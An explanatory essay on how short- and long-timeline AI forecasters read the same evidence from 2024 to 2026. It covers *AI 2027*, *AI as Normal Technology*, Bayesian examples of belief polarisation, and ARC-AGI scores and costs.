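# How short- and long-timeline camps read the same AI results, 2024–2026

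## The short- and long-timeline camps and what each expected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. In AI forecasting, a timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Between late 2024 and late 2026, test scores, model releases, trials with programmers, economic statistics and mathematical proofs provided a great deal of new evidence relevant to these estimates. People who expected AGI within a few years and people who expected it to take decades often took the same result as support for their own view.

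The two camps drew opposite conclusions from one survey of AI use, which neither disputed, because they disagreed about whether to count users or hours. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, cited the finding in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They saw it as a sign of slow adoption, because most of those adults used AI so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Later that year the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with much shorter timelines, quoted the same passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and concluded that AI looked like the fastest-spreading technology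 ever. The group argued that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that the hours would soon go up anyway.

### Some terms

Definitions of AGI vary a lot. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor group them by the criterion they use. Some are based on AI's effect on the world, like OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others are based on what happens inside the system: whether it understands causes, plans, and picks up skills the way people do. The most common kind is based on behaviour in controlled tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets a demanding bar in its briefing *AGI*, requiring AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

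A system can meet one definition of AGI and fall well short of another. The policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in 2026 that serious people had declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. A forecast date therefore means little without the forecaster's definition of AGI. It also matters whether the date is a median, the point by which the forecaster thinks the odds are even, or a mode, the single most likely year, which can fall well before the median.

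A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. It saturates when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Many of the disputed scores came from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. These models made inference compute important, meaning the computing power a model uses while answering rather than during training. Much of their training relied on verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The method suits mathematics and programming, but doesn't directly suit work such as writing a good legal brief. A fair amount of the disagreement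 is about how far skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

### *AI 2027*: automate the research first

People in the short-timeline camp think AGI, or the full automation of AI research, is more likely than not within about ten years. The camp's best-known text is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. *AI 2027* is a story, told almost month by month, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

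The argument in *AI 2027* is about feedback, with OpenBrain using its AI systems to speed up its own research. *AI 2027* tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". By early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, meaning the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure includes time spent waiting for experiments to run but excludes gains from buying more computing power, which *AI 2027* estimates account for about half of AI progress. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027. In March, OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed.

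All that labour raises the multiplier only to 4, because coding is no longer the scarce input and experiments and research judgement now limit progress. *AI 2027* therefore does include bottlenecks, but OpenBrain overcomes them by training its models in the skills that are still scarce, such as choosing which experiments to run, until its systems overtake humans at every task over the course of 2027.

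Part of the mechanism is a training loop. The company lets a model think for longer, or runs many copies and keeps the best answer, which is expensive but gives better work. It then trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. Kokotajlo and his co-authors note that early versions of this had worked for years in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked. In their scenario, by early 2027 models can judge less clear-cut work well enough for the loop to work on many other tasks.

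*AI 2027*'s forecast through 2026 mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The acceleration that sets its view apart comes in 2027. *AI 2027* acknowledged that the evidence for this part was thinner, and that the acceleration could plausibly run five times slower or faster than described.

The title has also misled people about the dates. When the authors published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians for AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast in 2026 that the scenario's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, for instance, moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

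### *AI as Normal Technology*: a long way from ability to impact

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay two weeks after *AI 2027*, by coincidence. "Normal" is a slightly unlucky word for what they mean, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class. Their claim is that AI will transform the economy over decades, because a new ability has to pass through several slow stages before it changes much. Researchers invent a method. Companies build products on it. People learn to use the products, and then organisations, laws and habits adjust. Narayanan, presenting the paper at a World Bank conference, paired each stage with the evidence that suits it:

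| Stage | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without an AI tool |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

On this view, a benchmark score is evidence only about the top row. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers on the US bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows very little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards recall, which isn't what lawyers are paid for. They call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

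Their examples for the lower rows come from the history of technology. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and the productivity gains appeared nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Self-driving cars had a feedback loop much like the one in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess in hours: better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. Developing the cars still took over two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone. A sepsis warning tool from Epic, a medical software company, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs during testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

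The AI Futures Project had two main objections. First, teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may be due more to how inefficiently current AI learns from data than to any limit the world imposes. The second objection, which seems stronger to me, is about who has to adopt AI.

In *AI 2027*, the adopters that count are the AI companies themselves, followed by government and the military, even though hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt AI. AI companies face little regulation and know their own tools better than anyone. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, made the same point to Narayanan in a debate that year, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, while Narayanan was thinking about how long AI takes to reach the last, most cautious employer.

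Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that a research loop inside a company would change much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they argue that the main limits lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

### Other reasons to expect a long wait

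Narayanan and Kapoor hold the diffusion view that AI's effects will be slow because adoption is slow, even if abilities rise fast. This differs from architecture scepticism, the view that language models lack something general intelligence needs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the most persistent architecture sceptic. He has argued for years that these models have no dependable model of the world and reason unreliably outside familiar territory, and that AI will need to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic methods. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, held a related position until late 2024. He defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data, and he thought language models mostly reapplied memorised patterns, so making them bigger would not produce AGI.

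In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, set aside the question of whether AI's inner workings are humanlike. They grant that a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3, with the same architecture, could arguably count as AGI under some definitions, but they expect it would still fail at many real jobs.

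Some economists and survey respondents also have long timelines, but theirs don't rest on any one theory of what AI is missing. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined answers gave even odds that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but even odds that they could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. The two questions sound similar, yet the answers are 69 years apart, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Narayanan and Kapoor, though regarded as sceptics, place their own expectations about AI's effect on labour at the more aggressive end of the range among economists.

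Because of these differences, a single result can count against one long-timeline view without affecting another, so the claim that "the sceptics were wrong" is usually too vague to check. If a language model solved puzzles unlike anything in its training data, that would count against the view that language models can only reapply memorised patterns. It would not count against the diffusion view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their slow timelines don't depend on capabilities hitting a wall, so a breakthrough shouldn't make readers doubt their view, and a disappointing release such as GPT-5 shouldn't persuade readers of it. The diffusion view would be in serious trouble if firms across the economy reorganised around AI within two years, but an architecture sceptic could still maintain that the work had needed less intelligence than everyone assumed.

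### The common ground

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which the two camps revised until both could sign it. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

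The essay uses the phrase "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Short of that point, both sides agreed, AI would behave like a normal technology. Their shared predictions carry hedges that are easy to drop in retelling:

- Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate within a few years. It is *possible* that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on the ARC-AGI puzzles too.
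- AI may still fail at mundane tasks. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. In early 2029 humans will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently (a forecast already under strain by late 2026, at least in mathematics).
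- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

Both sides agreed that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed "only barely", because Kokotajlo's median was by then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that for at least the next fifty years, humans would outperform the best AI in many jobs.

This list helps explain why both camps could claim most of what happened. An event that two theories both predict gives no reason to prefer either one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had forecast rapid gains, so a record benchmark score was on schedule for them. Narayanan and Kapoor had also forecast that benchmarks would saturate, and had explained in advance why high scores would be weak evidence that AI could do the underlying job. Similarly, an AI agent that bungles a purchase fits the gap between capability and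 reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it also fits *AI 2027*, whose chapter for mid-2025, "Stumbling Agents", describes assistants that impress in demonstrations and fail in practice.

The two camps still disagreed about how much weight to give each result. Both accepted that benchmark scores overstate real-world usefulness, but they disagreed about how much. *AI 2027* treated a few tests, such as RE-Bench, which sets AI agents research-engineering problems, as important evidence of how close AI research was to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the existing benchmarks had poor construct validity.

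Some results would separate the two views. Narayanan told Cotra that strong transfer from games and simulations to open-ended tasks would count against the idea of a speed limit, and so would an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra then asked him to suppose that AI companies were internally letting AI handle procurement, move significant sums and work at the level of a team lead. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views, though Cotra had already conceded that outsiders would probably never have the access to see it.

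## How one result can support opposite conclusions

Readers could draw a conclusion about timelines from the adoption survey only by adding a belief about whether it was better to count users or hours. Philosophers of science call this kind of background belief an auxiliary assumption, and they have argued for over a century about how far such assumptions let people keep a theory that the evidence seems to count against.

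### Duhem and Quine: beliefs face tests in groups

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists can't test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from it, they also have to make assumptions about other things, such as their instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

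*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one of Duhem's examples, the dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault's experiment supported the wave theory. Duhem thought physicists could still have kept the particle theory, if they had cared enough, by changing their assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

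Sometimes this kind of rescue is right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier worked out where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan didn't exist. The error this time was in Newton's theory, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit.

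The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He argued in 1951 that a person can hold on to any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of their other beliefs. Larry Laudan replied in 1990 that people can indeed do this, but nobody has shown that doing so is always reasonable. Quine agreed that many such changes would be ridiculous, though he thought the standards for judging them were themselves beliefs that people might revise. Laudan's distinction is useful here because a sceptic can always blame the benchmark for a high score, and an enthusiast can always blame it for a low one, whether or not the excuse is reasonable.

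### Hanson and Kuhn: what people see

The philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson introduced the term "theory-laden" for observation in 1958. He asked whether Kepler, who thought the Earth circled the Sun, and Tycho Brahe, who thought the Sun circled the Earth, saw the same thing at dawn. Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962, writing that what people see depends on both what they look at and what earlier experience has taught them to see (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)*, 2011). His evidence included an experiment with trick playing cards, in which people who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one and needed several more looks before they noticed anything odd.

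The philosopher John Norton thinks both men confused two meanings of "see". Kepler and Tycho received the same light but had different thoughts about it. In *The Terminal Obsession* (2025), Norton argues that rivals can usually go back to a description that favours neither theory, which he calls "winding back". Priestley and Lavoisier did this in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009). Both tested gases by adding nitric oxide over water and noting how far the water level changed. They reported the same levels, although Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, and Lavoisier thought it measured oxygen.

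With most AI results, the two camps can easily return to an observation they share. If a model answered 80 questions out of 100 correctly, they rarely dispute the number. Kuhn's claim about attention fits their disagreement better. He suggested that Galileo, watching a pendulum, would time the swings, while a follower of Aristotle would weigh the stone and time how long it took to come to rest. Both would have measured correctly without collecting the data the other wanted. Counting users and counting hours differ in a similar way.

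Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own dispute in similar terms. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, "interpretations of evidence", methods, predictions and possibly values. They think that because these parts reinforce one another, a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is surprisingly hard to construct. Each view rests on its own account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes a few claims from each may end up with an incoherent set. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. They also observed that each side seemed to be getting more certain about the speed of adoption as more evidence came in.

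Their warning against mixing claims still leaves room for being unsure. A person can give each worldview some probability and shift the weights as results arrive, without believing half of one and half of the other.

### Ann, Ben and a high score

Probability theory can explain how two careful people draw different lessons from one result. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update, a person multiplies their odds on the hypothesis by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises their confidence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

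Suppose AI timelines are either short or long, and the result, E, is a high score on a benchmark. If the benchmark is valid, E has a probability of 0.7 given short timelines and 0.1 given long ones. If the benchmark is invalid, E has a probability of 0.5 either way. Ann and Ben agree on all of this but have different priors for timelines and validity, which each treats as independent. Ann starts at 60% for short timelines and 80% for the benchmark being valid. Ben starts at 10% for short timelines and 20% for validity.

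Neither knows whether the test is valid, so each averages over the two possibilities. For Ann, the probability of E given short timelines is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. Given long timelines, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Her likelihood ratio is 0.66 / 0.18, or about 3.7. Ben's is about 1.3, because he thinks E would probably be noise.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, before E | 60% | 10% |
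| Test valid, before E | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of E if timelines are short | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Probability of E if timelines are long | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Short timelines, after E | 85% | 12.5% |
| Test valid, after E | 79% | 7% |

Both reasoned correctly from their starting points and moved towards short timelines, but the gap between them grew from 50 to 72 percentage points.

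The bottom row mostly explains Ben's reaction. He was fairly sure that timelines were long, so he expected a valid test to give a high score only 16% of the time, compared with 50% for an invalid one. When the high score came, he thought the most likely explanation was that the test was invalid. Ann expected a high score about equally often from a valid test (46%) and an invalid one (50%), so she learned a lot about AI from E but almost nothing about the test.

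More results of the same kind don't help much. A second high score, if it is independent of the first, raises Ann's estimate to 92% and Ben's to only 14%. Ben would need ten in a row to reach about 48%, and by then he would have to admit that an invalid test was unlikely to have produced such a run. In practice, successive scores on one benchmark are far from independent, so even ten would probably move him less.

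### When the two move in opposite directions

In this example, a high score can't make Ben *less* confident in short timelines. Even if he didn't trust the test at all, his likelihood ratio would be 1, which would leave his confidence unchanged. For Ann and Ben to move in opposite directions, one needs a ratio above 1 and the other a ratio below 1.

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp give a simple example of one observation supporting opposite conclusions in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). Smith and Jones leave an unfinished chess game in a faculty lounge. Two spectators glance at the board and agree that white is ahead. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. If they had agreed on who was playing white, both would have had to revise their opinions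 toward the same player, however much they disagreed at first.

Ben needs an assumption that plays the same role as the colour of the pieces. Suppose a company whose general progress has stalled is more tempted to train its models for the test. A high score on an invalid test would then be more likely if timelines are long (say 0.7) than if they are short (say 0.3). With those numbers, Ann's probability of short timelines still rises, to 81%, but Ben's falls from 10% to about 7%. Anyone who gives the test less than a 40% chance of being valid will also lower their probability of short timelines.

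Real people may not diverge for reasons this good. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies with opposite findings. Each group found more flaws in the study it disliked and came away surer of its own view. Lord and his colleagues accepted the extra scrutiny, since it is sensible to be suspicious of a report of a miracle cure. But they objected to people then using the discounted evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified discounting it.

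Jern and colleagues reply that even this can be correct. If two test results conflict and one of them was unlikely to begin with, a doctor has good reason to treat that one as an error and trust the other more. They tested a problem like this on 417 people online. When greater certainty was the mathematically correct response and people had been asked to pick the likelier of two conflicting medical tests, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become *less* certain. So people seem to follow the rule to some extent, though many don't follow it at all. Jern and colleagues add that a possible rational explanation of the death-penalty result isn't necessarily the actual one.

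Ben would definitely be wrong to use the same result twice, a related mistake that is easy to make. Suppose he first lowers his trust in the test to 7% because of the high score, and only then asks what the high score implies about timelines. He would arrive at 11%, when the right answer is 12.5%.

### Five questions between a result and a conclusion

Validity is only one of the assumptions that can separate people who accept the same number. Most arguments over AI results come down to one or more of five questions:

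- Validity: does the test measure what it names?
- Cost and reliability: at what price does the AI succeed, and how dependably?
- Trend: what should people compare the result with, and how far ahead can they extend the line?
- Transfer: does the skill carry over to other work?
- Bottleneck: what else limits the outcome, once AI can do the task?

Two people might find little to disagree about on any one of the five questions and still differ widely on whether all five have favourable answers. Someone who treats the questions as independent and is 95% confident of a favourable answer to each will be 77% confident that all five are favourable. Someone who is 80% confident of each will be only 33% confident.

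Not every conclusion depends on every step. For a forecast that AI will soon automate AI research, the only bottlenecks that matter are those inside the AI companies. The diffusion view depends mainly on the bottleneck question, while architecture scepticism depends mainly on validity and transfer.

Past scores can't by themselves settle where the next ones will fall, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Whether people fit a straight line, an exponential or a curve that flattens out depends partly on other things, such as what they believe is driving the progress.

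### Telling a fair assumption from special pleading

Ben relied heavily on his doubts about the test, and such doubts are easy to invent after an unwelcome score. Special pleading means making an exception for one's own belief without a good independent reason. Three checks help to catch it.

The first test is whether the person stated the assumption before the result. Ben did in the example, and Narayanan and Kapoor set out their complaint about construct validity before most of the disputed scores arrived. But this test can't be decisive, since astronomers thought of Neptune only after they found that Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit. Their late assumption was respectable because it predicted a position in the sky that anyone could check. It also helps if the assumption has some support apart from the theory it protects. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that this sort of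 independence can prevent circular reasoning when background theories shape the evidence. Ann can check Ben's objection if he distrusts a benchmark because its answers had leaked onto the internet, but not if his only reason is that the score was too high to be believed.

The second test is whether the person applies the assumption to both welcome and unwelcome results. The physicist Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil, failed this test in April 1912. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop while his apparatus seemed to be working well. Then he calculated the charge, found that it didn't fit his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or a reason for leaving it out.

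If the benchmark score had been low, Ben's 20% trust in the test would have justified lowering his estimate from 10% to about 8%. If he instead treated the test as certainly valid, he would lower it to under 4%, and his trust in the test would then depend on its result. A person who calls a benchmark meaningless when scores rise but revealing when they stall makes the same error, as does an enthusiast who does the reverse.

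The third is whether any possible result would contradict the assumption. In the 1920s, researchers in Hans Pettersson's laboratory reported seeing faint flashes on a screen and took them as a sign that certain elements were breaking up under bombardment. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory couldn't find the flashes. James Chadwick, Rutherford's colleague, visited Pettersson's laboratory and secretly switched the equipment between its normal setting and one in which no particles could reach the screen. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both settings, so their reports were worthless as evidence, and both laboratories came to reject them.

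Someone who would count any AI result as a point for their side is breaking the standard rules of probability. Before the score came out, Ann was 60% confident in short timelines and gave a high score a probability of about 47%. A high score would raise her confidence to 85%, and a low one would lower it to 38%. Weighted by how likely she thought each score was, those two figures average to the 60% she started with, as they must for anyone who follows the rules. If Ann could tell in advance that the next result would leave her surer of short timelines whichever way it went, she should have been surer already.

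The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks most defences of polarisation fall short here. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he points out that they can explain why people move apart after a given piece of evidence, but not why people's beliefs so often drift in a predictable direction. Dorst believes that even predictable drift can be rational, but his argument in *Rational Polarization* requires giving up some of the standard assumptions that Ann and Ben relied on.

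## ARC-AGI puzzle scores and the cost of solving them

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a person or a program can learn a new rule from a few examples. He made 1,000 of them by hand and gave each a different rule, so that nobody could prepare for a particular puzzle. Solvers need only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, simple counting, and the difference between inside and outside. They don't need language or facts about the world. Children typically have core knowledge before age four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

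A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. Each pair shows a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first "before" grid is black with two blue outlines, a closed square and a square with one cell missing from a side. In the "after" grid, yellow fills the closed square and nothing else has changed. The second pair has a closed rectangle and an L-shaped line, and only the rectangle is filled. The third has four outlines, and the two with gaps stay empty. The rule is to fill every closed outline with yellow. The test grid contains a crooked closed loop, unlike anything in the examples, next to a large rectangle with a gap. The solver has two attempts to get every cell right.

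Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while two people who tried the hidden test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Crude programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. These results fitted Chollet's view of language models as memorisers. He thought a model fetched one of millions of small procedures stored from human writing, so it did well on familiar tasks and failed when no procedure fitted. In June 2024 he complained in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that people were "confusing skill and intelligence".

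If he was right, AGI required an idea that nobody had thought of yet. Four years of building larger models had raised ARC-AGI scores by five percentage points.

### What o3 scored, and how

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, along with a record on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Chollet's foundation had tested a preview version on 100 unpublished ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote, gives two scores. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 got 75.7%, within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing power, it got 87.5%. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked on ARC-style tests, understood the attempts to be independent runs, with the most common answer winning. She discussed the result the next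 day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*

OpenAI had trained this o3 model on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. Chollet published those puzzles to teach solvers the format, so training on them didn't break any rules. But nobody outside OpenAI knew how well o3 would have done without them.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so the testers left that run off the leaderboard. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less computing power per question and no direct training on ARC. The December scores therefore showed what OpenAI could achieve with a model that customers couldn't buy. It isn't clear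 how much of the drop came from the lack of ARC training and how much from the reduced computing power.

### A breakthrough, and not AGI

Chollet's announcement contains the main points of both camps. He called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and told readers that all their intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. For people with short timelines, this was close to a concession. Scores on the best-known test of what language models supposedly couldn't do had risen from 5% to 75.7% within a year. Mitchell reported that many people on social media were predicting that such systems would soon beat humans at most reasoning tasks.

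He also wrote that o3 was not AGI. It still failed about 9% of the public puzzles at the highest setting, including some that people find very easy. He did not think the result vindicated scaling either, because putting more computing power into GPT-4 would not have produced these scores. He credited a new idea that GPT-4 lacked, with o3 searching through many possible chains of thought, probably with a second model judging them, to build a new procedure for each puzzle.

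This defence of Chollet's earlier view depends on how o3 worked, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought talk of tree search was misguided and that o3 could be a single language model generating text in the usual way. If Chollet was right, an architecture sceptic could say that language models alone had failed and that something else had succeeded. If Lambert was right, different training had given a language model the ability that Chollet said it lacked, which would be stronger evidence against architecture scepticism.

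Mitchell had different doubts. She liked ARC because it was meant to be solved with little or no training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and not much computation. The winners of the 2024 ARC competition had violated all three conditions, for instance by generating extra examples to train on. In her view, o3 clearly violated the condition on computation. She was also unsure whether it had learned the concepts behind the puzzles. DeepMind once trained a network to play the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had learned which action to take for which pixels, without any concept of a paddle. Mitchell wanted to see o3 tested on variations of the same puzzles, and on the same concepts outside coloured grids.

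Some of the low scores that supported long timelines may have come from models losing track of the grid rather than from poor reasoning. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar doubled every row and column of puzzles that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could solve. The rule stayed the same, but the model often failed on the larger grid. Models read these grids as long strings of digits and may lose their place in them.

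### What a high cost shows

ARC Prize currently estimates that o3 cost $26 a puzzle for its lower score and $4,560 a puzzle for its higher one. These estimates are rough because OpenAI never sold the preview version of o3, so ARC Prize had to use another model's list price. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle to solve them.

The higher score looks like especially poor value. Spending 172 times as much roughly halved the share of failed puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%, at about $38,000 for each extra puzzle solved.

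As a point about economics, the objection was sound but temporary. A system that charges $4,560 for a $5 job won't replace anyone, but Chollet himself expected the price to fall quickly, and it did, even on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the version he released in March 2025:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | 2.9% | $2.52 |
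| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's added software | 54% | $31 |

NVARC's score comes from a separate, fully hidden set of puzzles, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, within about eight months the score rose roughly tenfold while the cost fell to a third. The top scores remained expensive. In the last row, Poetiq's software, which makes the model repeatedly revise its answers, added 23 points but multiplied the cost per puzzle by 38.

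Cost can also be evidence about intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as *efficient* learning, so for him a system that needs a thousand attempts has shown less of it than a person who needs one. Mitchell first called o3's method "brute force", then withdrew the term because a trained model was choosing sensible lines of thought to explore. She settled on "heuristic search", the method the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov.

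A system that needs less search or less experience would answer this version of the objection, whereas cheaper chips would only run the same search for less money. Very small networks provide some evidence that such systems are possible. Chollet and colleagues describe one with 7 million parameters, far fewer than language models have, that scored 45% on the original puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and got about the same score.

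But these cheap results seem to show that a program can do fairly well on ARC without much general intelligence. The tiny networks that produced them can't hold a conversation or write a program, and their scores, though on public puzzles, came within ten points of the released o3's. Someone who dismissed o3's score because it was expensive should be careful about dismissing these because the solvers are so small, because although both complaints can be right, together they leave hardly any way for a machine to pass.

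### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 91%

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but used more complicated rules, often several at once. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The best reasoning models scored under 3% that spring. In June, ARC Prize called this a complete failure and said it could "very confidently" conclude that AGI still needed new ideas.

By January 2026, with scores above 50%, Chollet and colleagues thought that high accuracy on these puzzles now required only engineering, while high efficiency still required new science. They also suspected that models had been trained on too much ARC material. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours in ARC, but the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The hidden puzzles remained secret, but they resembled the public ones closely enough for familiarity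 to help. They couldn't tell how much it helped, or whether the training on ARC material was deliberate.

The efficiency gap then closed faster than this suggested. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles in that year's competition, whose results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous winner. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline, so none of them depended on sending each puzzle to a giant commercial model. It is harder to say whether they contain the new science that Chollet and colleagues had in mind or only very good engineering.

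### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal, and has to work out the game by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number people needed the first time they played. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

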